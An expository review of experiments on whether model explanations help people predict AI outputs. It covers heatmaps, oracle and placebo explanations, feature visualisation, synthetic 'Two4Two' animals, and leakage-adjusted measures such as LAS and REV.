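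They did learn something about editing. People who had seen the student's weights and word lists flipped 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations, even though the highlights and lists were no longer shown. About a fifth of their edits used words from the lists. For the logistic regression, people flipped 36.7% of reviews with the weights on the screen, against 8.2% without, but the two groups were nearly equal on the test reviews, where the weights were hidden. The paper's text reports the extra fall in confidence on those test reviews as significant, but the interval in its regression table, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

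An editor who remembers a few words that BERT associates with genuine reviews can insert them and watch the confidence change. Predicting BERT's answer is harder because the same person has to weigh all the words already in the review, many of which favor opposite answers. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend editing tasks as a finer measure of understanding. Their results show that simulation accuracy can miss partial knowledge. But editing with live feedback doesn't show that people can anticipate a model's answer, so it can't replace a prediction test.

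The highlights also differed in quality. People trusted LIME's highlights and made 67% of their first word substitutions among the top fifth of highlighted words, but these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by Integrated Gradients or the student. LIME therefore seems to have failed because its explanations were poor, not because people ignored them. Together, the student's weights could reproduce most of BERT's answers, yet people who saw them highlighted predicted BERT with only 56% to 61% accuracy. They saw only the weights of words in their training reviews, and they probably also had trouble combining the weights.

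### A heatmap that contains the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to rule out poor explanations by constructing a good one, a synthetic "oracle" heatmap designed to indicate the right answer. This deliberate label leakage would normally ruin a test, but here it sets a rough upper limit, because a real heatmap is unlikely to hold more information about the answer.

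The analysis covers 42 people with some experience of machine learning. They worked with image classifiers that detect trains and buses, and did two tasks:

- **Model selection:** They judged which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. One classifier had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses. This task is about correctness, so it isn't simulation.
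- **Counterfactual simulation:** They saw an image with the classifier's answer and predicted whether the answer would change after a program blurred a box 60% as wide and 60% as high as the image.

Each task began with 32 examples showing the classifiers' answers. One group saw no heatmaps, and six groups saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle heatmaps, either with the examples only or also during the test. Each group had five to seven people.

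| Heatmap | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after a correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals are wide because there were so few people, and the oracle could have raised accuracy by 20 points in either task without the difference being significant.

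The distance from a perfect score is more informative. In model selection, comparing the two classifiers' oracle maps always indicated the right answer for an individual image. Twelve questions were of this kind, and three asked more generally which classifier to deploy. Someone who followed the maps on the first 12 and guessed on the other three would average 90%. The people who had the oracle during the test scored 75.6%, with an interval from about 67% to 85%. The same calculation isn't possible for the counterfactual task, because its oracle maps gave only a general hint about the classifier.

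Participants had to work out what the oracle's maps meant. If a classifier reported a train or bus, its map marked a vehicle, or a rectangular patch if there was no vehicle. If it reported neither, the map marked some other object. When both classifiers gave the same answer, their maps marked the same object, but the more confident classifier's map was brighter. One participant worked out much of this system, choosing the second classifier whenever the first one's map marked a car. Another concluded that one classifier looked for straight lines and the other for rough edges.

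A null result with such a heatmap implies that adding information to heatmaps may not be enough, because a more faithful attribution method won't help people who can't tell what the highlighting means. But a sentence naming the better classifier would hold the same information as the oracle heatmap, and nearly everyone could use it. The result is therefore evidence that people have difficulty using heatmaps, but it doesn't show that they would fail with any good explanation. A larger experiment could explain the oracle's rules to half the participants and measure how much of the shortfall disappears.

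With SmoothGrad, people scored 80.0% when they had heatmaps only with the examples and 48.9% when they also had them during the test. Seven of the 18 people whose heatmaps disappeared before the test said they had matched test images to similar examples, compared with one of the 18 who kept their heatmaps. Looking at a heatmap may have replaced a more useful strategy, although these groups are too small to be sure.

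The curve experiment by Baer and colleagues is a larger test of near-ideal heatmaps, without leakage. One group of 51 people saw heatmaps that correctly marked the deciding part of each curve, apart from some added noise. They still had to learn that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other. Their average accuracy was 69%. Twenty-three scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Because everyone in the experiment had heatmaps, it can't measure how much the heatmaps helped, but it does show that many people fail to learn a simple rule even when a heatmap marks the right place.

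### Describing a model and predicting it

Im and colleagues also asked people to describe how the classifiers worked and report that explanations made the descriptions more accurate, but the evidence for this is narrow. In model selection, the most important fact was that one classifier mistook cars for trains or buses. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned its errors on cars, compared with three of the 24 with real heatmaps and one of the six with no heatmaps. The real heatmaps made no visible difference, and the advantage of oracle maps over no heatmaps could easily be due to chance.

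In counterfactual simulation, people with heatmaps gave worse descriptions than people without them. Blurring sometimes made the classifier miss a train, but in the examples it never made it report one it had not reported before. Five of the six people without heatmaps noted this, compared with three of the 24 with real heatmaps and four of the 12 with oracle maps. Even in groups this small, the gap between no heatmaps and real ones is unlikely to be due to chance. The heatmaps may have distracted people from a simple pattern or given them something else to write about.

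Yet the people who described this pattern most often didn't predict well. If the classifier had reported no train or bus in about half of the test images, someone who applied the pattern to those images and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%, but the group without heatmaps scored 56.9%.

Baer and colleagues found that naming the rule and scoring well did not always go together. Among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 14 named the rule, and 12 of those scored at least 80%. But another 11 people also scored at least 80% while naming the wrong pattern or none. In the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them reached that score.

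Psychologists saw a similar split long before explainable AI. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) found that practice made people better at controlling a computer-run system but no better at answering questions about it. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through what they were doing.

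People may predict a model well from associations they can't put into words. They may also describe its behavior correctly but too generally to predict a particular case. A developer who learns that a classifier confuses cars with buses can't tell from that what it will do with one half-hidden van, but might check the training labels. A prediction test would understate how useful that knowledge was to the developer.

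### Random weights as a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, measured people's decisions rather than their ability to predict a model's output. Each of 796 online participants chose ten times which of two models would predict the prices of new Airbnb listings more accurately. The screen showed both models' predictions for a sample listing, along with their errors.

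Below these, a bar chart showed how much weight each model gave to features such as the number of bedrooms. Some participants saw the true weights of a linear model, fitted by ridge or lasso regression. Others saw SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The placebo group saw random numbers. The better model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the worse one on Los Angeles listings, and Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings. Some participants saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with an extended set.

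| Explanation | 19 features | Extended set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Random weights | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

The placebo group, which saw random weights, scored 60.2%. Without this group, a score of 60% might have looked like a benefit of the explanations. The model with the smaller error on the screen was the better one in six of the ten pairs on the extended set, and in five with 19 features. The placebo group's scores are almost exactly what people would get by always choosing the model with the smaller error, although the instructions had warned them not to rely on it. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people did this but didn't test it.

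SHAP beat the placebo by about 7 points overall, but part of this lead may come from the models it explained, which were different pairs from those in the ridge and lasso groups. On the extended set, the accuracy scores of the two SHAP models differed by 0.36, while those of the linear pairs differed by about 0.15. A larger difference may be easier to spot whatever the explanation. With 19 features, the linear pairs differed by only about 0.01, so neither model was much better than the other, and low scores there are weak evidence against the explanations.

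Dinu and colleagues also wanted to challenge the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but they had no group without explanations. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) included such a group in an experiment where 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, mostly with a model's help. The average error was 10.0 years without the model and 8.4 with its prediction alone. It was 8.0 with the prediction and a real heatmap, and 8.7 with the prediction and a random heatmap that marked the background. The heatmaps made no significant difference, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year.

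This result is also about decisions, where people can accept the model's guess and ignore the heatmap. Neither placebo study shows that attributions fail to help people predict a model. Colin and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They compared real heatmaps with a model-independent one, and several of the real heatmaps did better.

### Too much to add up

The clearest evidence that people struggle to use explanations comes from models simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict a linear model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted it best. Those who saw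 the weights of the eight-feature model made larger errors than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this last result in an unplanned analysis and attribute it to information overload.

Both sets of visible weights were complete and exact, so poor explanations can't account for the difference. If eight weights are too many, it isn't surprising that the weights of all the words in a hotel review didn't help people predict a logistic regression. People can also misread individual highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that the length of a highlighted word affects how important people think it is.

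Poor explanations remain part of the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. These methods may still work in some cases, but they offer no guarantee. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps from another attribution method made people more accurate at predicting an image classifier's output on new images, but their accuracy reached only 60.7%.

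The role of weak designs is harder to assess. Long practice in the hotel-review experiment produced no clear gain in prediction, so brief training is unlikely to be the only obstacle. The oracle experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. But people in it fell short of a perfect score, and this, together with the results for eight-feature models, makes difficulty in using explanations the best supported of the three reasons. That difficulty depends on the task, since the word lists that didn't help people predict BERT's answers did help them change those answers.

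## Example images as the baseline to beat

A method that beats a no-explanation baseline or a placebo may still be worth little. Anyone who can run a model can collect example images and sort them by the model's response, and people in the visual question answering experiment learned a lot from examples alone. An elaborate explanation method should therefore teach people more than examples do. When researchers in Tübingen and Berlin compared explanation methods with example images, none of the methods was clearly better overall.

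### Guessing what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had people predict the activation of a single unit inside an image network rather than the network's final answer. A unit is one of the network's thousands of filters, and its activation is a number measuring how strongly it responds to an image. One unit may respond to stripes and another to dogs' heads. Nobody has prior knowledge of a particular unit, and there is no true label that people could give instead of a prediction.

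Researchers often explain units by feature visualisation. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The result usually looks noisy, so researchers add constraints that make it smoother and more natural. Supporters argue that the synthetic image isolates what the unit responds to. A photograph of a dog is harder to interpret because it contains eyes, fur and perhaps grass, any of which could be activating the unit.

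In each trial, people saw two new photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and picked the one they thought activated it strongly. Some trials had no reference images. In the others, the two photographs appeared between nine references that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it very weakly. These references were either synthetic images or natural photographs. Ten people who were familiar with such networks did all three kinds of trial, on 45 units. A second experiment added people without this background. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the main comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

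| Experiment | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 experts | 82% | 92% |
| Laboratory, 10 experts and 13 lay people | 72% | 91% |
| Online, 260 people | 65% | 84% |

Natural images led to higher scores than synthetic ones each time, by 10 to 19 points. They also did better when people saw only a single, strongly activating image, scoring 73% against 64%. The two laboratory experiments and the online one used somewhat different units, so the drop in scores for synthetic images is hard to interpret.

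Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (*p* = .44), though with 10 people in one group and 13 in the other, the study could have missed a modest difference. The natural images helped both groups more than the synthetic ones did. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units picked because their visualisations looked easy to interpret than for units picked at random.

Without references, people performed close to chance because they had only two unrelated photographs and didn't know what the unit responded to. Almost all of the accuracy with references therefore came from the references.

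The natural references had an advantage because the test images were also natural photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use natural test images, but people may still have picked the photograph that looked most like the references without understanding the unit.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

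The 2021 experiment made this kind of matching harder. People saw two copies of the same photograph, which activated the unit strongly. Each copy had a plain square covering 40% of its width and height. The square's position reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units with five groups of 50 online participants:

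| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | about 67% |
| Nine natural images, a mixture of both kinds, or natural images blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Participants did better with any of the four kinds of reference than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Success depended on knowing which part of the photograph mattered, so if synthetic images isolate causes, this task should have shown it. The data are still consistent with an advantage of several points for synthetic images. The two first authors also took the test and were only 1 to 6 points more accurate than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

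The references added about 7 points, and even that may overstate their effect. People with references had to get a whole block of practice items right, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed more than five attempts. The group without references had no such requirement, because its practice items had no obvious answer. The groups with references may therefore have been more capable or better prepared.

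People without references scored 10 points above chance, which is more than the references added. They had never seen the unit respond to anything, so they must have relied on general ideas of what a unit could detect. Two simple rules of this kind were each right 63% of the time. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was more visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast, such as a patch of blue sky. When the researchers combined three authors' judgments about the main object by majority vote, the object rule reached about 70%, which is higher than the average for individual participants with any kind of reference.

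The rules work because the network learned to classify objects, so its units often respond to parts of objects. People's choices agreed only moderately with the rules that the researchers could compare trial by trial. Agreement was highest with a rule based on where people tend to look in a picture, so some participants may have assumed that the most eye-catching part mattered.

Choosing an unfamiliar target does not remove this form of the prior-knowledge confound. Its effect also depends on the question. General ideas about units barely helped people choose between two unrelated photographs, but did help them choose between two parts of the same photograph.

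### Resemblance and elimination

Natural images lost their lead when both options came from the same photograph, as we would expect if resemblance had produced much of that lead. But the occlusion test was also harder, and may have been too insensitive to show a difference between kinds of reference.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) strengthen the suspicion in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which used the original task on nine networks. People scored about 80% with natural images, which helped more than synthetic ones in every network tested with both. They then made the task harder for two of the networks by using less extreme test images. When these came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A score of 92% on the most extreme photographs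 is therefore weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit's response to ordinary ones.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced human judgments with a computer measure of how similar images look, and its scores correlated well with people's. This makes it more plausible that people matched images by appearance, though it doesn't prove that they did.

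People can also find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one, a strategy some of Borowski's participants mentioned. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one test photograph shows corn, the answer must be the other one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. People still scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

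Colin and colleagues treat these scores as inflated baselines. But the weakly activating images are part of the explanation, and they teach people something about the unit by showing what barely activates it. The control shows that people can score high without knowing what activates the unit, but not that the extra accuracy came from prior knowledge.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues find a larger gain for ViT-B/32 (27 points) than for ResNet-50 (23 points). However, dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain over its baseline gives roughly 57% for both networks. The baselines also came from different participants than the original scores, so it is safer to conclude that the original ranking is unreliable than that the true ranking is the reverse.

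In their replacement test, people see a synthetic image, nine natural images and heatmaps of where a feature appears in them, then click where they expect the feature in a new image, with no second photograph to rule out. The features are also different. A single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had found in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that this can hide differences between networks in tests of single units. The 2026 test therefore uses a technique that separates a network's activations into patterns that are each meant to have one meaning.

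Average scores for six networks ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation. The occlusion experiment suggests that people could score above 50 without an explanation by clicking on the main object, so 50 is not a no-explanation baseline. This strategy might also work better for some networks than others. Measuring what people score without an explanation would take a group that clicks without seeing any references.

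### Invented animals with known biases

Photographs show familiar objects, and researchers can't easily control which features a network learns from them. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) therefore created a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has a spine of four blocks and legs made of four more. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. Leg positions in a small middle range fit both animals equally well.

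Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used the program to build in two biases:

- **Colour** gave extra information. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The bias faded as the leg position became clearer.
- **Block shape** gave no extra information. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape was random when the leg position was ambiguous.

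Background colour and body posture were unrelated to the animal. Sixt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96.7% accuracy, then changed one attribute at a time to check what it had learned. Changing the leg position reversed its answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, shape in 3.9%, bending in 3.6% and background in 2.6%. Shape was barely ahead of bending, but changes in shape tended to push the classifier's score in a consistent direction, while changes in bending or background did not. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant.

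Participants saw one of three explanations, each with 50 images:

- **The sorted grid** was the baseline. It showed example images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies according to the classifier's score.
- **Counterfactual images** showed an animal changing gradually as the classifier's score rose. The classifier turns an image *x* into a list of features *z* by a function φ that it can reverse exactly, and its score is *w*·*z* + *b*. Adding a multiple α of the weights *w* to the features raises the score by α(*w*·*w*). Reversing the function gives the new image, φ⁻¹(*z* + α*w*).
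- **Concepts** were five patterns that a program found in the classifier's activations. Each appeared as two rows of five images, with the matching regions highlighted.

People then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. This is not a simulation test, because nobody predicted an output. Sixt and colleagues considered prediction too difficult for lay people. A first study with 43 people had confirmed that the grid left room for improvement, since only 49% recognised that colour mattered. The main study analysed 192 people, with these shares of correct answers:

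| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid overall (*p* = .44). They were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for background. The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images, although it hardly mattered to the classifier. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

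Exclusions may also explain part of the counterfactuals' small overall lead. After the study, Sixt and colleagues removed people whose written answers showed that they had badly misunderstood the task or had copied and pasted. They excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals and 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If those people would have scored poorly, the exclusions favoured the counterfactuals.

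Participants shown the concepts did much worse than guessing. If the concepts had only confused them, they would have scored about 50%, so the concepts must have led them to the wrong answers. Participants complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate legs, colour and shape. That explains why many missed the relevant attributes, but not why four in five thought the background mattered.

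The grid's score also needs careful interpretation, because its columns show which attributes go together with the classifier's answers. Clear Peekies were mostly cubic, so shape would have gone together with those answers even if the classifier had ignored it, and people may have been right about shape for the wrong reason. Colour mattered more to the classifier but was harder to see in the data, and only 59% got it right. Plain examples are a strong baseline for predicting a model on similar images, but they can't separate the attributes a model uses from those that merely go together with its answers. Changing one attribute at a time can separate them, provided that nothing else changes.

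### What invented material gains and loses

The Peeky is an invented animal, so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge of the classes or share the classifier's mistakes about familiar objects. The unfamiliar leaves in the meta-predictor experiments served a similar purpose, as do renamed classes in tests with language models. With invented animals, researchers also know what the classifier uses, which they can't know with real leaves.

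Participants still have some knowledge of the task, because they have to learn it first. The tutorial introduced the two animals, which differ in their legs. Someone who remembered that and ignored the explanation could have called the legs relevant and everything else irrelevant, and been right about three of the five attributes, or 60%. The study had no group without an explanation, so it is better to compare the grid's 81% with 60% than with 50%.

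Many participants assumed that if colour mattered, every Peeky would have to be one colour, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Like the belief that units respond to objects, this is a general assumption about how classifiers work, so people can still apply it when the animal is unfamiliar.

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their animals would probably fail on real images whose important features overlap in the same way, as skin colour and face shape do. The argument is convincing for explanations that only highlight a region, since highlighting can't separate colour from shape on a block or on a face. It is less convincing for concepts in general. People who see a highlighted chainsaw blade can name it and draw on what they know about chainsaws, but they have no such knowledge of a Peeky's blocks. Using invented animals to remove prior knowledge may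 also have removed what people need to understand a concept.

Success with invented animals may not carry over to photographs either. The counterfactual images had few attributes to change, and a slight shift in background colour was enough to mislead some people. A photograph has many more attributes that could shift by accident. An experimenter could test how much familiarity matters by building the same bias into images of invented animals and realistic images of familiar ones, then comparing each explanation with the sorted grid on both.

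## Written explanations that give the answer away

Explaining some items and testing on others prevents label leakage. This is hard to do with written explanations, because a language model usually writes each one for a single question and often includes its answer. Researchers have proposed several corrections since 2020, but each has gaps. Attribution methods can also leak the answer.

### How an explanation leaks

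Hase and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The task model chose exhaustion and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The simulator, also a language model, predicted this choice correctly only when it saw the explanation as well as the question. But anyone who read the explanation and the three options would choose exhaustion, even without seeing the question. The better prediction is therefore not evidence that the simulator learned why the model preferred exhaustion to passing out.

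An explanation can give the answer away without stating it. In SNLI, another common dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) quotes a human explanation for a neutral pair: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The phrase "does not imply" points to the neutral label without naming it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) notes that explanations of the form "A is a B" are similarly associated with implication, and "A is not a B" with contradiction.

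Human explanations usually give the answer away. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of explanations do so in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97% in e-SNLI, a similar collection for SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to find the correct answer from the human explanation alone, and it succeeded on 84.84% of CoS-E and 97.67% of e-SNLI. Both teams used the same datasets and the same language model, T5-Base, so the close match is unsurprising.

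These rates include lucky guesses. If a simulator guesses at random among three options whenever an explanation reveals nothing, it will be right in about a third of those cases. A measured rate of 85% would then mean that about 78% of explanations leaked the answer.

### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, or LAS, to measure how much an explanation helps a simulator predict a task model's output, beyond giving that output away. For each item, the simulator predicts the output from the input alone (*a*), from the explanation alone (*k*), and from both (*b*). Each variable is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

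The score for one item is *b* − *a*. It is +1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The simulatability gain is the average score over all items.

The explanation-only prediction serves as the test for leakage. If *k* is 1, the item goes into the leaking group, and if *k* is 0, it goes into the non-leaking group. LAS is the plain average of the gains in the two groups:

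- LAS₁ = average of *b* − *a* over the leaking items
- LAS₀ = average of *b* − *a* over the non-leaking items
- LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

The groups get equal weight whatever their size. Otherwise the leaking group would dominate the result, because most explanations leak.

Here is the calculation for ten invented items:

| Items | Input only (*a*) | Explanation only (*k*) | Both (*b*) | Score per item |
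|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | wrong | right | right | +1 |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 50% with the input alone to 80% with the explanations, a gain of 30 points. On the leaking items, 1 to 8, the net gain is four items out of eight, so LAS₁ is +50 points. On the nonleaking items, 9 and 10, the net loss is one item out of two, so LAS₀ is −50 points. The LAS is the average of the two, which is 0. One item in the small group counts as much as four in the large one. If the explanation had not misled the simulator on item 9, accuracy would have been 90% and the LAS would have been 25 points.

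Hase and colleagues trained a T5-Base model with 220 million parameters as the simulator, using the task model's outputs. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation, so that one simulator could predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. Without this step, simulators relied too heavily on the explanations and did worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have lowered the baseline and made the explanations look more useful.

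### High accuracy with a negative score

Hase and colleagues computed LAS for explanations from humans and from four task models built on T5-Base. For the human explanations, the simulator predicted the human's answer. Two of the task models used one network to answer and explain. The other two used separate networks, and the answering network took the explanations as input. The table gives simulation accuracy with explanations, and LAS in points with the margin of its 95% confidence interval.

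| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| One network, explains from the question alone | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| One network, explains its chosen answer | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Two networks, one explanation per question | 93.87% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
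| Two networks, one explanation per option | 99.84% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

The second row has the largest contrast. With those explanations, the simulator predicted the task model's SNLI answers with 93.72% accuracy, yet the LAS was −15.83. Hase and colleagues attribute the low score to non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. Even a small group of such explanations can lower the LAS this much. Suppose that 90% of explanations leaked and raised accuracy on their examples by 3 points, while the other 10% lowered accuracy on theirs by 35. Overall accuracy would fall by less than one point, but the LAS would be −16.

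The size of that result depends on chance in training. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models from two other random starting points, the LAS was −5.55 and −4.66, so the published figure is the most negative of the three. The LAS of human explanations on CommonsenseQA was more consistent, at 14.73, 15.46 and 16.16. On SNLI it ranged from 1.68 to 5.34, and it fell to −1.09 ± 2.69 when the simulator was a different language model, RoBERTa-Large. The evidence that human explanations help is therefore much stronger for CommonsenseQA than for SNLI.

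Hase and colleagues also tried to reduce leakage through training. They rewarded the task model when the simulator could predict its answer from the question and explanation together, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough. For one model on CommonsenseQA, the leakage rate fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Its LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, but that change was not statistically significant. Only one of the four models they trained this way had a statistically significant improvement in LAS.

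### Human simulators and crowd ratings

An explanation that helps a T5 model may not help a person. To check, three of the paper's authors took the simulator's place for 600 items, again with the input, the explanation or both. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked the answer and 0.29 for the item scores.

The correlation of 0.53 allows many disagreements. The authors could recover the answer from 87 (41%) of the 214 explanations that T5 put in the non-leaking group, which is often small but determines half of the LAS. Item scores agreed less well. Among the 159 items where the explanation corrected T5's prediction, it also corrected the human's prediction in 50. In another 104 it made no difference to the human, who could often predict the answer from the question alone. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores from human simulators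 would be closer to zero than T5's. Some of the mismatch may come from training, since T5 had learned from thousands of examples and the three authors had no practice phase.

They then asked online workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings showed no clear relationship with the item scores, so here too they could not replace a prediction test. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone. When it could, ratings were 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI. The workers had been told to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer, so they weren't necessarily rewarding repetition. Good explanations may tend to make the answer clear.

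### What the adjustment leaves in

If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. LAS is also fragile when that group is small. At a leakage rate of 97%, about 300 non-leaking items out of SNLI's 9,824 test items determine half the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking item.

Questions with leaking explanations may also differ in difficulty from those with non-leaking ones. In one of the two-network models, explanations tended to leak on questions where the simulator could already guess the output, so those explanations had little room to improve the simulator's accuracy. A model whose explanations leaked on hard questions would get a higher LAS₁, even if its explanations were no better. The two groups can also contain different questions for different models, because the grouping depends on each model's explanations.

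Analyzing the leaking group separately does not remove the leakage. The group's gain still compares a simulator that was given the answer with one that was not. In the ten-item example, copying the answer could account for the entire +50 points.

The non-leaking group has the opposite problem, because it includes explanations that give away an answer other than the one being explained. One human explanation for CommonsenseQA read, in full, "being able to use", which was the text of one option, but the person had chosen "economic boom". The simulator couldn't infer the person's choice from the explanation, so the item counted as non-leaking, with a score of −1.

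LAS also treats leakage as yes or no, although it is a matter of degree. Hase and colleagues tested whether this matters by dividing explanations into as many as 100 groups according to how probable the explanation alone made the output. LAS usually changed by less than one point and the ranking of methods almost always stayed the same, so using only two groups made little difference in their data. But finer groups don't solve the other problems, because LAS still compares predictions made with the leak to predictions made without it within each group.

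### REV and the vacuous rationale

One remedy is to include the answer in the baseline. *REV* (Hanjie Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a "vacuous rationale", which joins the question and answer in one sentence and adds nothing. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. An explanation gets credit only for information that the vacuous rationale lacks.

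REV uses two language models. One estimates the probability of the answer from the vacuous rationale *b*, and the other from *b* together with the real explanation *r*:

REV = log P(answer given *r* and *b*) − log P(answer given *b*)

If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that supports a different answer scores below 0. Unlike a count of right and wrong predictions, the score also reflects changes in confidence.

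Vacuous rationales got high LAS scores but low REV scores on ECQA, a later collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while LAS reversed the last two. Some agreement between REV and the raters was expected, because the raters had judged how much an explanation added to the question and answer, which is what REV is meant to measure. Human explanations had REV scores of 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, whose explanations researchers already knew were of lower quality. The score was only 0.08 on e-SNLI, because many of its explanations follow a template such as "A implies B".

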